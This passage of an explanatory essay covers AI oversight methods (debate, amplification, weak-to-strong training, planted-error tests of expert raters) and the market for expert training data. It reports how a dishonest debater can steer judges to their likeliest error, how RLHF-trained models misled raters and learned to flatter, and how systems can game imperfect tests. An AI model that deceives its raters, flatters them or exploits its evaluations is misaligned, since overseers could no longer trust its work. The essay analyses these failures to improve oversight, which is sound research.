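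Each group had only 25 people, so each row includes only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, and gaps of seven or even 11 points could be due to chance. Even when people saw both sides, they were right only about 60% of the time, so two arguments from a model are far from a substitute for knowledge of the subject.

### Debate

In debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. Developers reward each model for winning, which should train it to expose the other's mistakes. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method at OpenAI in 2018. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute, which would make honesty the best strategy.

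The theory implies that a judge may need to examine very little. Suppose a model claims that 1,024 invoices add up to $512,000. It must then split the invoices into two halves and state a subtotal for each. Its opponent picks the half it disputes, and the model splits that half in the same way. After ten splits, one invoice is left. If the original total was false and every pair of subtotals added up correctly, at least one subtotal was false at each split, so an opponent that always picks a false one will reach an invoice whose amount the model misstated. The judge has to check only ten additions and one invoice, instead of all 1,024 invoices.

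Irving and his co-authors expressed this in terms of computational complexity. A judge with limited time who sees a single written argument can verify answers in the class of problems called NP. With a debate between perfect players, the same judge can decide problems in PSPACE, which most researchers believe is much larger. In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras showed that the number of human judgements can stay constant however long the underlying reasoning is, and that the honest side needs only a feasible amount of computing.

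These results depend on several assumptions:

- The reasoning can take the form of precise steps, so that any false conclusion contains a false step.
- The honest debater can find that step.
- Training produces debaters that play close to optimally.
- The judge is right about the step in dispute.

Human judgement of the last step in a debate deserves the most suspicion. Even if a judge misreads only one invoice in 1,000, a dishonest debater can put the false figure on a smudged invoice where a 1 looks like a 7. The judge's rare error then decides the whole case. Debate can reduce the amount a person has to judge, but it may direct them to the point they are most likely to get wrong.

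Finding the false step can also be too hard. Experiments with human debaters in 2020 revealed long arguments with wrong conclusions in which the honest side couldn't locate the flaw. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a remedy in which one model breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. Their guarantee still holds only if tiny changes in those estimates don't affect the conclusion. Training is another weakness, because self-play in a two-player contest can produce a strong program that still loses to an unusual strategy, as the attacks on KataGo showed.

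In the best-known experiment with human judges, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had AI models debate questions about stories from the same collection Wen's team used. The models could read the story and quote from it, and a program marked which quotations were real, but the judges could see only the debate. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Judges also chose correctly more often when the debaters were more persuasive.

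Wen's team had found that a more persuasive model misled its raters. The obvious difference is that Khan's judges also heard an opponent arguing just as hard for the other answer. They could also trust the marked quotations, which prevented some of the fabrication that fooled Wen's raters. But a debate about a short story is much easier to follow than one about the safety of a new drug. In another 2024 study, from Google DeepMind, weaker AI models stood in for the human judges. Debate gave better results than a single AI adviser, but when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate wasn't consistently better than the judge answering alone.

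### Splitting a task into parts

Amplification lets a person tackle a question that is too large for them by dividing it among copies of a model. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a cycle:

1. A person receives a question and breaks it into smaller ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
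4. Training teaches the model to give that combined answer directly.

The cycle then repeats with the improved model. A second model learns to imitate how the person divides questions and combines answers, so the person doesn't have to take part every time.

One of the paper's five test problems resembles a fixed shuffle of 64 cards. The expert knows only where one shuffle moves each card. To find where a card goes after two shuffles, the expert asks the model where one shuffle moves it, then asks again from the new position. Once the model has learned to answer for two shuffles, the expert can work out four with two questions. After five doublings, the model can answer for 32 shuffles, although the expert never had to follow more than one.

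The method solved all five problems almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers. It used between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to divide a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. If a similar ratio held for real work, a small amount of expert judgement could train a very capable system.

Nobody knows whether this method would work with people. In every test, a hand-written algorithm took the person's place, and the problems had exact solutions. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't show whether people can divide up interesting real tasks. Errors can also accumulate. If each answer about a single shuffle were right 99% of the time and any mistake spoiled the result, an answer about 32 shuffles would be right only about 72% of the time.

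### Christiano's comparison with AlphaGo Zero

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano describes DeepMind's Go program as a proof of concept for this approach. In both cases, a fast system learns to imitate a slower and better process built from many uses of itself:

| | AlphaGo Zero | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Fast system | The network's first guess at a move | The model's direct answer |
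| Slower process | Tree search guided by the network | A person coordinating many copies of the model |
| Training | The guess moves towards the search's choice | The direct answer moves towards the combined one |
| What settles which results are good | The rules of Go | The person's judgement |

The comparison fits the learning process well. The card problem even shows the same gradual improvement as Go.

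The last row fits less well. A commenter on Christiano's essay observes that somebody eventually wins a game of Go, even if both sides play badly, and that this keeps the network's estimates tied to reality. A respondent concedes that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" in this sense than amplification in general. There, if the person combines answers badly, the model learns to do the same, and no final score reveals the mistake.

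Christiano and colleagues use the design of a public transport system as an example. Copies of the model could estimate the building costs, the number of passengers and the effect on the landscape. People can eventually check some of these estimates against results such as the construction bill, though perhaps ten years later. Such results can't settle how much landscape to give up for shorter journeys. Christiano and colleagues say that a person has to be involved because the objective exists only in how that person combines the answers. The person in amplification keeps defining the goal with each decision, whereas the search in AlphaGo Zero serves a goal that people had already defined.

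This is a reason to keep people involved, but it also makes their weaknesses matter more. Tree search improves play by looking at later board positions, whereas dividing a question improves the answer only if the person divides it sensibly. Christiano and colleagues assume this and argue that the assumption is modest, because the team needs to be only slightly better than a single copy for training to make progress, and human organisations often outperform individuals. But a committee can also be confidently wrong, and training would preserve its error.

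### Learning from a weaker teacher

Critiques, debate and amplification all try to improve the human judgement. Weak-to-strong training accepts flawed labels and relies on the student to do better than its teacher. OpenAI tested this in 2023 by letting a small model play the part of the human rater. The small model labelled examples, and a much larger model learned from those labels, mistakes included. The researchers measured the result with

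gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If a teacher is right 60% of the time, a student trained on its labels is right 72% of the time, and the same student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, then the student trained by the teacher has recovered 12 of the 20 percentage points, or 60% of the gap.

On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 when the training also favored its own confident answers over conflicting labels. The method did much worse at training reward models, the use closest to human rating. There, simple training on the weaker model's labels recovered only about a tenth of the performance gap between that model and GPT-4 trained on correct labels.

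A strong student can outperform its teacher because it has already learned much of the task in pretraining, and the labels mainly indicate which task is intended. Human errors, unlike random ones, often follow a pattern that the student can learn. If raters consistently prefer flattery, a capable student can learn that preference as easily as the intended rule, and will then apply it more consistently than the raters did. The experiment is therefore better evidence about careless raters than about deceived ones.

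### Experts who saw planted errors

All forms of assisted rating depend on people keeping some independence from the AI that helps them. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured this directly. Twelve experts with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each score, and could change their own. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with false ones at least two points away from the original. They had told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that some scores had been changed.

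After unsuitable cases were removed, 26 planted errors remained. The experts objected to these errors 44% of the time and to correct AI scores 10% of the time. They caught larger errors more often, objecting to two-point errors 29% of the time and four-point errors 55% of the time. If an AI judge made 50 mistakes in 1,000 scores and experts reacted in the same way, they would object to 22 of the mistakes and 95 of the correct scores. Most objections would be unfounded, but reviewing 117 scores is much less work than checking 1,000.

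The experts often failed to object to a bad AI score, but they seldom moved their own scores towards it. They revised only 21% of their 312 ratings where the AI score was a planted error, and 17% of those revisions, or about 11 ratings, moved towards the false score.

The order of the steps probably helped, because each expert committed to a score before seeing the AI's and so had an opinion to defend. The planted errors were also easier to catch than many real ones. Dong and colleagues kept only errors that an expert could verify from the video alone, and nobody had trained the AI to make them convincing, whereas RLHF had that effect on the arguments in Wen's experiment.

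The AI's unaltered scores seem to have helped the experts, whose average error on those items fell from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw the AI's assessment. In one biology video, all 12 experts had accepted a wrong statement about when a cell copies its DNA, and the AI caught it. But the researcher who set the reference scores had also seen the AI's comments. With references based only on the experts' first ratings, the gain shrank to between 0.05 and 0.10 points. No group rated the videos twice without AI help, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

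Agreement among the experts also rose, from 0.38 to 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Dong and colleagues count this as independent evidence that the AI helped, but it is weaker than it looks, because 12 people who each move slightly towards the same AI score will agree more even if that score is wrong.

### Matching the help to the failure

Help is most likely to work when raters are misled by a persuasive answer, provided the help includes a case against the answer and some evidence they can verify. An explanation from the model that wrote the answer can mislead them further. So can a critic model rewarded for winning raters' approval, because it may learn to confirm their first impressions. Developers can avoid this by rewarding critics for finding planted errors, as OpenAI did when training CriticGPT.

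A critic trained with the wrong reward would not have prevented the GPT-4o problem either. Asking raters about accuracy and tone separately, and testing specifically for flattery, would have worked better. Both are cheap, and neither requires raters to be smarter than the model.

When experts disagree about standards, AI help can make the disagreement harder to see. One psychiatrist might give a chatbot's mental-health answer a 4 for boundaries and another a 2, but if the AI judge gives it a 3, both may settle on 3. The developer then sees agreement, although the psychiatrists still disagree about whether a chatbot must remind people that it is an AI. A more useful assistant would point out that they are applying different rules, so that someone with authority can choose between them.

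AI help also makes it easier for raters to copy the AI. A complete ban like the one for OpenAI's contractors makes sense for reference labels, which must be independent of the AI judge they test. For other labels, a ban would deprive raters of help that could catch real errors. A developer can allow help and still protect independence by recording each rater's verdict before showing the AI's, and keeping both.

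Planted errors can then show which raters are still judging the work themselves. If an expert has a 44% chance of catching each error, and the catches are independent, the chance of missing ten in a row is about 0.3%. A rater who just accepts the AI's scores will miss all ten. The developer also has to count objections to correct scores, because a rater could otherwise pass the test by objecting to everything.

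## What people are still paid to judge, and whether that limits progress

Experts who can catch an AI system's mistakes are scarce, and developers compete to hire them. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, AI companies' spending on outside data has risen in two years to billions of dollars a year, on top of tens of billions for computing. If AI systems can improve only by learning what experts know, progress may slow once the systems have learned it all.

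### What developers buy

For a feature in The Verge, Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 people who do this work. Many write rubrics, often as part of a package. The same worker or another may also write the ideal answer, called a golden output, and then every step that leads to it, worded as a chatbot's private reasoning. Other workers grade the rubrics.

Developers sometimes want only requests that their model can't yet handle, which workers call stumpers. These take time to find because a model's failures are hard to predict. A model that can answer advanced physics questions may tell a traveller to change between train lines that don't connect. On some projects, teams of lawyers, bankers or consultants spend days writing emails, meeting notes and forecasts for an imaginary company. A second team then looks for tasks involving these documents that the model fails, and writes rubrics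 and answers for them.

Suppliers build tests in a similar way. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) uses 50 simulated tax assignments with 1,789 files. In one example, a client who moved out of her flat in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but didn't warn her that she would lose it if the sale slipped past the end of August 2027. A checker could confirm the dates, but deciding that a competent adviser would have mentioned the deadline took knowledge of the profession.

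OpenAI has also asked for real work. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, which relays a Wired report, describes a project with the supplier Handshake AI in which contractors uploaded files from past or current jobs, along with the original request from a manager, for example. According to an internal document, the aim was to measure how well models perform such tasks, so at least some of the files are for testing. Contractors had to remove confidential material themselves, and legal experts warned that they might miss some.

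The number of people who do this work is hard to establish because suppliers' counts are generous. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, claims that Mercor has more than five million experts in its network "getting paid to train frontier AI models". But Mercor's own figure in Dzieza's feature is about 30,000 people working each week, or 0.6% of five million. The more than 700,000 graduates Scale AI claims may also include many with no current work. Fortune (2026) reports that 80% of the contractors Mercor hired in 2025 were based in the United States, and that some work 10 hours a week and others 40 or more.

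Financial records are better evidence of demand. Zhidongxi's *The AI "Data Factory" Behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by The Information, puts Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million, up 70% from a year earlier. About 91% of that revenue came from developers of large general-purpose models, and about two-thirds of it went to contractors. By June, revenue had reached an annual rate of $2 billion. At the same two-thirds share, contractors would receive about $3.7 million a day. That roughly matches The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, which reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day.

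This averages about $133 a day for each contractor. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering attorneys $400 an hour, a rate that pays $133 in 20 minutes. Most contractors must therefore earn much less per hour or work few hours.

General work pays badly, and the rates can fall without warning. About 5,000 people were tagging Instagram videos for Meta through Mercor, at $21 an hour, when Mercor ended the project early in November 2025. It then invited them to do the same job for $16 an hour, below California's minimum wage. The work was still available, so the pay cut is evidence of weak bargaining power more than of falling demand. Amazon's closure of Mechanical Turk, however, suggests that demand for the simplest tasks has fallen.

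Some staff raters do better, at least for a time. Khaleda Khan, one of four journalists the Reuters Institute interviewed, corrected transcripts and unnatural phrasing for xAI's chatbot Grok and earned more than journalism paid. xAI did not renew her contract after six months. Two of the other journalists, who were paid by the hour or task, usually earned less from AI work than from reporting.

Specialists can also run out of work. A worker with a master's degree in linguistics told Dzieza that they had spent a year steadily writing rubrics for questions the models couldn't answer. By late 2025, the models could find the right papers on almost any obscure theory or Indigenous language. The worker and everyone else on the project went from writing three or four rubrics a week to one at best, and the project ended.

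### What the spending shows

Developers evidently think these judgements are worth more than they cost. This is evidence that people are useful at current prices, which is the weakest of the three senses of "necessary". A company that spends tens of billions of dollars on computing might sensibly pay millions to improve a model a month sooner, even if a slower method without people would reach the same result. The $400 an hour paid to an attorney also partly reflects what the attorney could earn from clients.

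Successful spending can even end the need for more, as it did for the linguists. Some human work might also be indispensable but cheap. For example, 1,000 hours of labelling a year might be enough to keep a developer's AI judges calibrated. At $400 an hour, that would cost $400,000, about a tenth of what Mercor pays its contractors in one day.

Foody claims that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve, and Mercor's $20 billion valuation depends partly on investors believing something like this. The best argument for the claim is that a model lacks information about how a particular company wants its work done. But the company's own staff and records could supply much of it.

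Mercor's forecasts, reported by Zhidongxi, are more mixed for its contractors. It expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030. That would cap contractors' share of revenue at 44%, down from about two-thirds. Their total pay would still grow if revenue rose by more than about half. Mercor also expects AI developers to supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as it sells more to other businesses.

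### Beyond what experts can teach

In *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026), Tom Davidson considers what happens when AI systems know more than the experts who train them. He expects AI to take over the research that improves AI, so that each generation helps to build a better one, and asks whether a shortage of human data would stop this process.

Davidson's first premise is that developers have mostly improved their data by extracting knowledge people already have. They filter out bad text, hire experts to demonstrate tasks, and have models rebuild software that people wrote. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, and Scale AI has moved from crdowdsourced work towards credentialed specialists. He calls the best data that developers can easily get this way the human-quality ceiling. A skilled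 student's demonstration falls below this ceiling, while one by a future superintelligence would be above it.

Human experts cannot provide examples of above-human performance. To improve beyond the human level, an AI system has to make its own better examples, which Davidson thinks will be harder but possible. The system could spend a long time working out a demonstration and then learn to produce it quickly, as AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search. It could also set itself tasks that are easier to create and check than to solve. Davidson says human experts already build environments in which models produce better work than people do.

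He then argues that losing human teachers would slow every stage of progress by about the same proportion, so progress could still accelerate. Suppose three successive improvements would take 12, 8 and 5.3 months if experts could always supply better data. The table shows how long they would take without it, in months:

| | First improvement | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts can still supply better data | 12 | 8 | 5.3 |
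| Every improvement takes 50% longer | 18 | 12 | 8 |
| The delay multiplier is 1.5, then 2.25, then 3.4 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

The middle row is Davidson's case, in which each improvement still arrives faster than the one before. In the bottom row, the acceleration disappears because making good data gets harder at each stage. His conclusion therefore depends more on whether the handicap grows than on how large it is at the start. The handicap might stay constant in mathematics, where a proof checker works equally well however clever the proof is, but it would probably grow in fields where better work takes longer to judge.

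Davidson gives a reason to think the slowdown will be small. Data quality is already near the human ceiling in many areas, so if progress there hasn't slowed, the ceiling can't matter much. This is a useful test, but experts can still help until data quality reaches the ceiling, so steady progress near it doesn't show that progress will continue at the same pace beyond it.

New methods would bring a second slowdown, which Davidson calls a paradigm tax. Today's models learned about the Transformer, the design behind most language models, from millions of human-written explanations and programs, which wouldn't exist for a design invented by AI. AI systems could write their own explanations, but Davidson accepts that models often learn less from synthetic text than from human text. He would still be surprised if both kinds of data problem more than doubled the time AI takes to improve itself.

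### Fields with nothing to learn from

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026), formerly a researcher at the policy group GovAI, doubts that a system could get that far without learning from the world outside the data centre. He thinks that most fields lack any usable record of what works, let alone an expert-quality one. He accepts that AI may automate its own research, but not that superintelligence in other fields would quickly follow.

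Reed argues that models become good at what they have practised, and that developers often add skills one by one. The supplier Mechanize says each of its training environments takes one engineer a week to build and is meant to fix one observed failure. The internet contains an enormous amount of actual code, but for most other work it contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

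Even a system that needs only a thousandth as many examples as today's models can't practise a job for which it has none. Reed and Davidson disagree about this less than it first appears. Both expect AI to need real examples of most jobs, but Davidson thinks an efficient learner could manage with a small number collected late in the process.

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* gives some support to the claim that most fields lack a signal. Of the 923 occupations it counts, only 208 have even one task with at least five test prompts. The figure is 29 of 36 for computing and mathematical jobs, but 12 of 89 for healthcare practitioners. Mercor sells tests, so it benefits from pointing out gaps. The map covers only public tests that require models to act as agents and that models haven't yet mastered, so it leaves out private collections such as OpenAI's. The lack of a test for an occupation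 also doesn't show that one couldn't be written.

Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He argues that an isolated AI system that improved itself against its own tests would only appear to approach superintelligence. As evidence, he cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the AI-written changes that automatic graders had accepted.

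Imperfect tests can still produce real progress. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 versions of a system and keeps the one with the highest score. Real ability varies between versions with a standard deviation of one point, and the test adds an unrelated error with the same standard deviation. If both follow a normal distribution, the winner will score about 4.6 points above average but will really be about 2.3 points better, so about half of the measured gain is real.

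Reed's stronger conclusion holds only if the test's errors grow as the system learns to exploit them. This happened when Shafayat and colleagues rewarded a model for agreeing with itself. But they could tell when to stop training by using a small set of problems with known answers, so occasional outside checks may be enough in mathematics. Reed is worried about fields where nobody has comparable answers.

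Reed also argues that some information doesn't exist until people respond to something new, so better tests can't supply it. Diners may not know whether they want a new kind of restaurant until one opens, and their choice will depend on what other restaurants do next. Reed traces the idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that markets reveal preferences and knowledge that no planner could gather in advance. According to Reed, even an extremely intelligent simulator would lack this information.

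If this is right, progress depends on people, but most of them don't work for a data supplier. Customers provide the evidence by buying or leaving, which resembles Silver and Sutton's proposal that AI systems learn from consequences. Reed therefore expects power to shift towards organisations with records of real economic activity. That would benefit a manufacturer with decades of production data, but it gives chatbot raters little reason to expect lasting work.

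### How far learning transfers

Davidson and Reed agree that current models often transfer skills poorly, but they disagree about whether AI could invent a learning method that works almost everywhere. Davidson points to AlphaZero, whose training procedure carried over between games although its networks did not. The Transformer likewise began with text and now handles images, sound and robot control.

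These examples show that a procedure can spread across fields, but each new use still required suitable data and a way to measure success. The examples support Davidson's claim about learning methods better than they support the claim that a new field would need little human input.

Davidson proposes that AI systems develop a learning method on some digital tasks and then test it on very different ones, such as specialised accounting software or a complicated government computer system. A method that succeeded on all of these would probably work in an ordinary office too. Reed doubts that researchers inside a data centre could tell which method was better without a varied set of real problems. But a few real jobs might be enough for that comparison, and Davidson assumes AI companies will have access to some.

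Developers' data buying today looks more like Reed's account. Dzieza describes a cycle in which a developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry, pays for a batch of chemists' work, and pauses to see whether it helped. The developer may then ask only for organic chemists, or move on to biology. But this doesn't show which view is right, because Davidson also expects today's methods to need a lot of data for each skill. Absolute Zero improved at mathematics by practising on code, so some transfer does occur, though both of those subjects have checkers.

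A better test would track how many hours of expert work a model needs to learn each new occupation. For example, an AI agent trained mainly on programming and mathematics could receive the same manuals and practice cases as a new employee in hospital billing. The results would favour Davidson if such agents became competent in one unfamiliar job after another and needed fewer examples each time, and Reed if every occupation still needed its own large batch of tasks, even after AI had taken over most AI research.

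### How much can be simulated

Davidson thinks AI systems could build virtual tasks that closely resemble real ones, using information from the internet, paid experts and companies that already use AI. In Transformer's account of the sceptics' case, Reed replies that a model can't accurately simulate something it doesn't yet understand, and that it needs real data to understand it.

Reed illustrates this with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He plans his strategy for weeks, and the plan is useless within about five minutes. The rules are public, so an AI system could simulate the game exactly, but it couldn't be sure how a particular group of players would behave. Diplomacy agents trained only by self-play had the same difficulty.

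A simulation can be useful even if it predicts people imperfectly. If it could reduce 1,000 ideas for a restaurant to the ten it rates most promising, real customers would only need to judge those ten. That would be enough for Davidson's argument, provided the ten include some good ones. But a restaurant may take a year to succeed or fail, and faster thinking won't shorten that year. Reed therefore argues more convincingly for a limit on the speed of improvement than for a barrier to it.

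Developers could test which view is right by ranking several versions of a system in simulation, then having real users try them all, including those that did badly, and ranking them again on the results. If the two rankings continued to match as the systems improved, people would have less to add, as Davidson expects. If simulated scores kept rising while results with users levelled off, Reed would be right. RSI Arena compared benchmark scores with people's votes, but it covered only ten models, too few to settle the question.

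People who build simulations say they still depend on experts. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which makes training environments for several leading AI companies, including some that teach models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text. He told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire" (specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses), and that trying to go too fast would "just produce slop". McIntyre has a commercial interest in stressing this scarcity because he sells the expertise, but he also thinks the constraint could eventually ease.

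### How long the real data would take

Davidson estimates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they could supply about 300 years of experience. He thinks AI would then automate most work in competitive industries within about a year of completing its rapid self-improvement. Reed told Transformer that collecting such recordings would take months, that the first attempt to use them would fail, and that delays like these could add several years.

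The recordings would show how people work, but not always whether the work was good. A consultant's recording might end with a slide deck recommending a merger, years before anyone knows whether the merger succeeded. OpenAI's collection of past work has the same limitation if it contains only the request and the finished file. Someone would have to add the later result or an expert's opinion of the work.

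Companies may also refuse to share their data, because doing so could reveal their methods to competitors. AI suppliers currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. Davidson expects exclusive contracts to solve this, with each company getting an AI system that learns from its data and works only for that company. Such contracts would slow learning, since a system trained at one firm couldn't use what another had learned at a competitor. Davidson still expects companies in competitive industries to agree to share their data once a rival has adopted AI.
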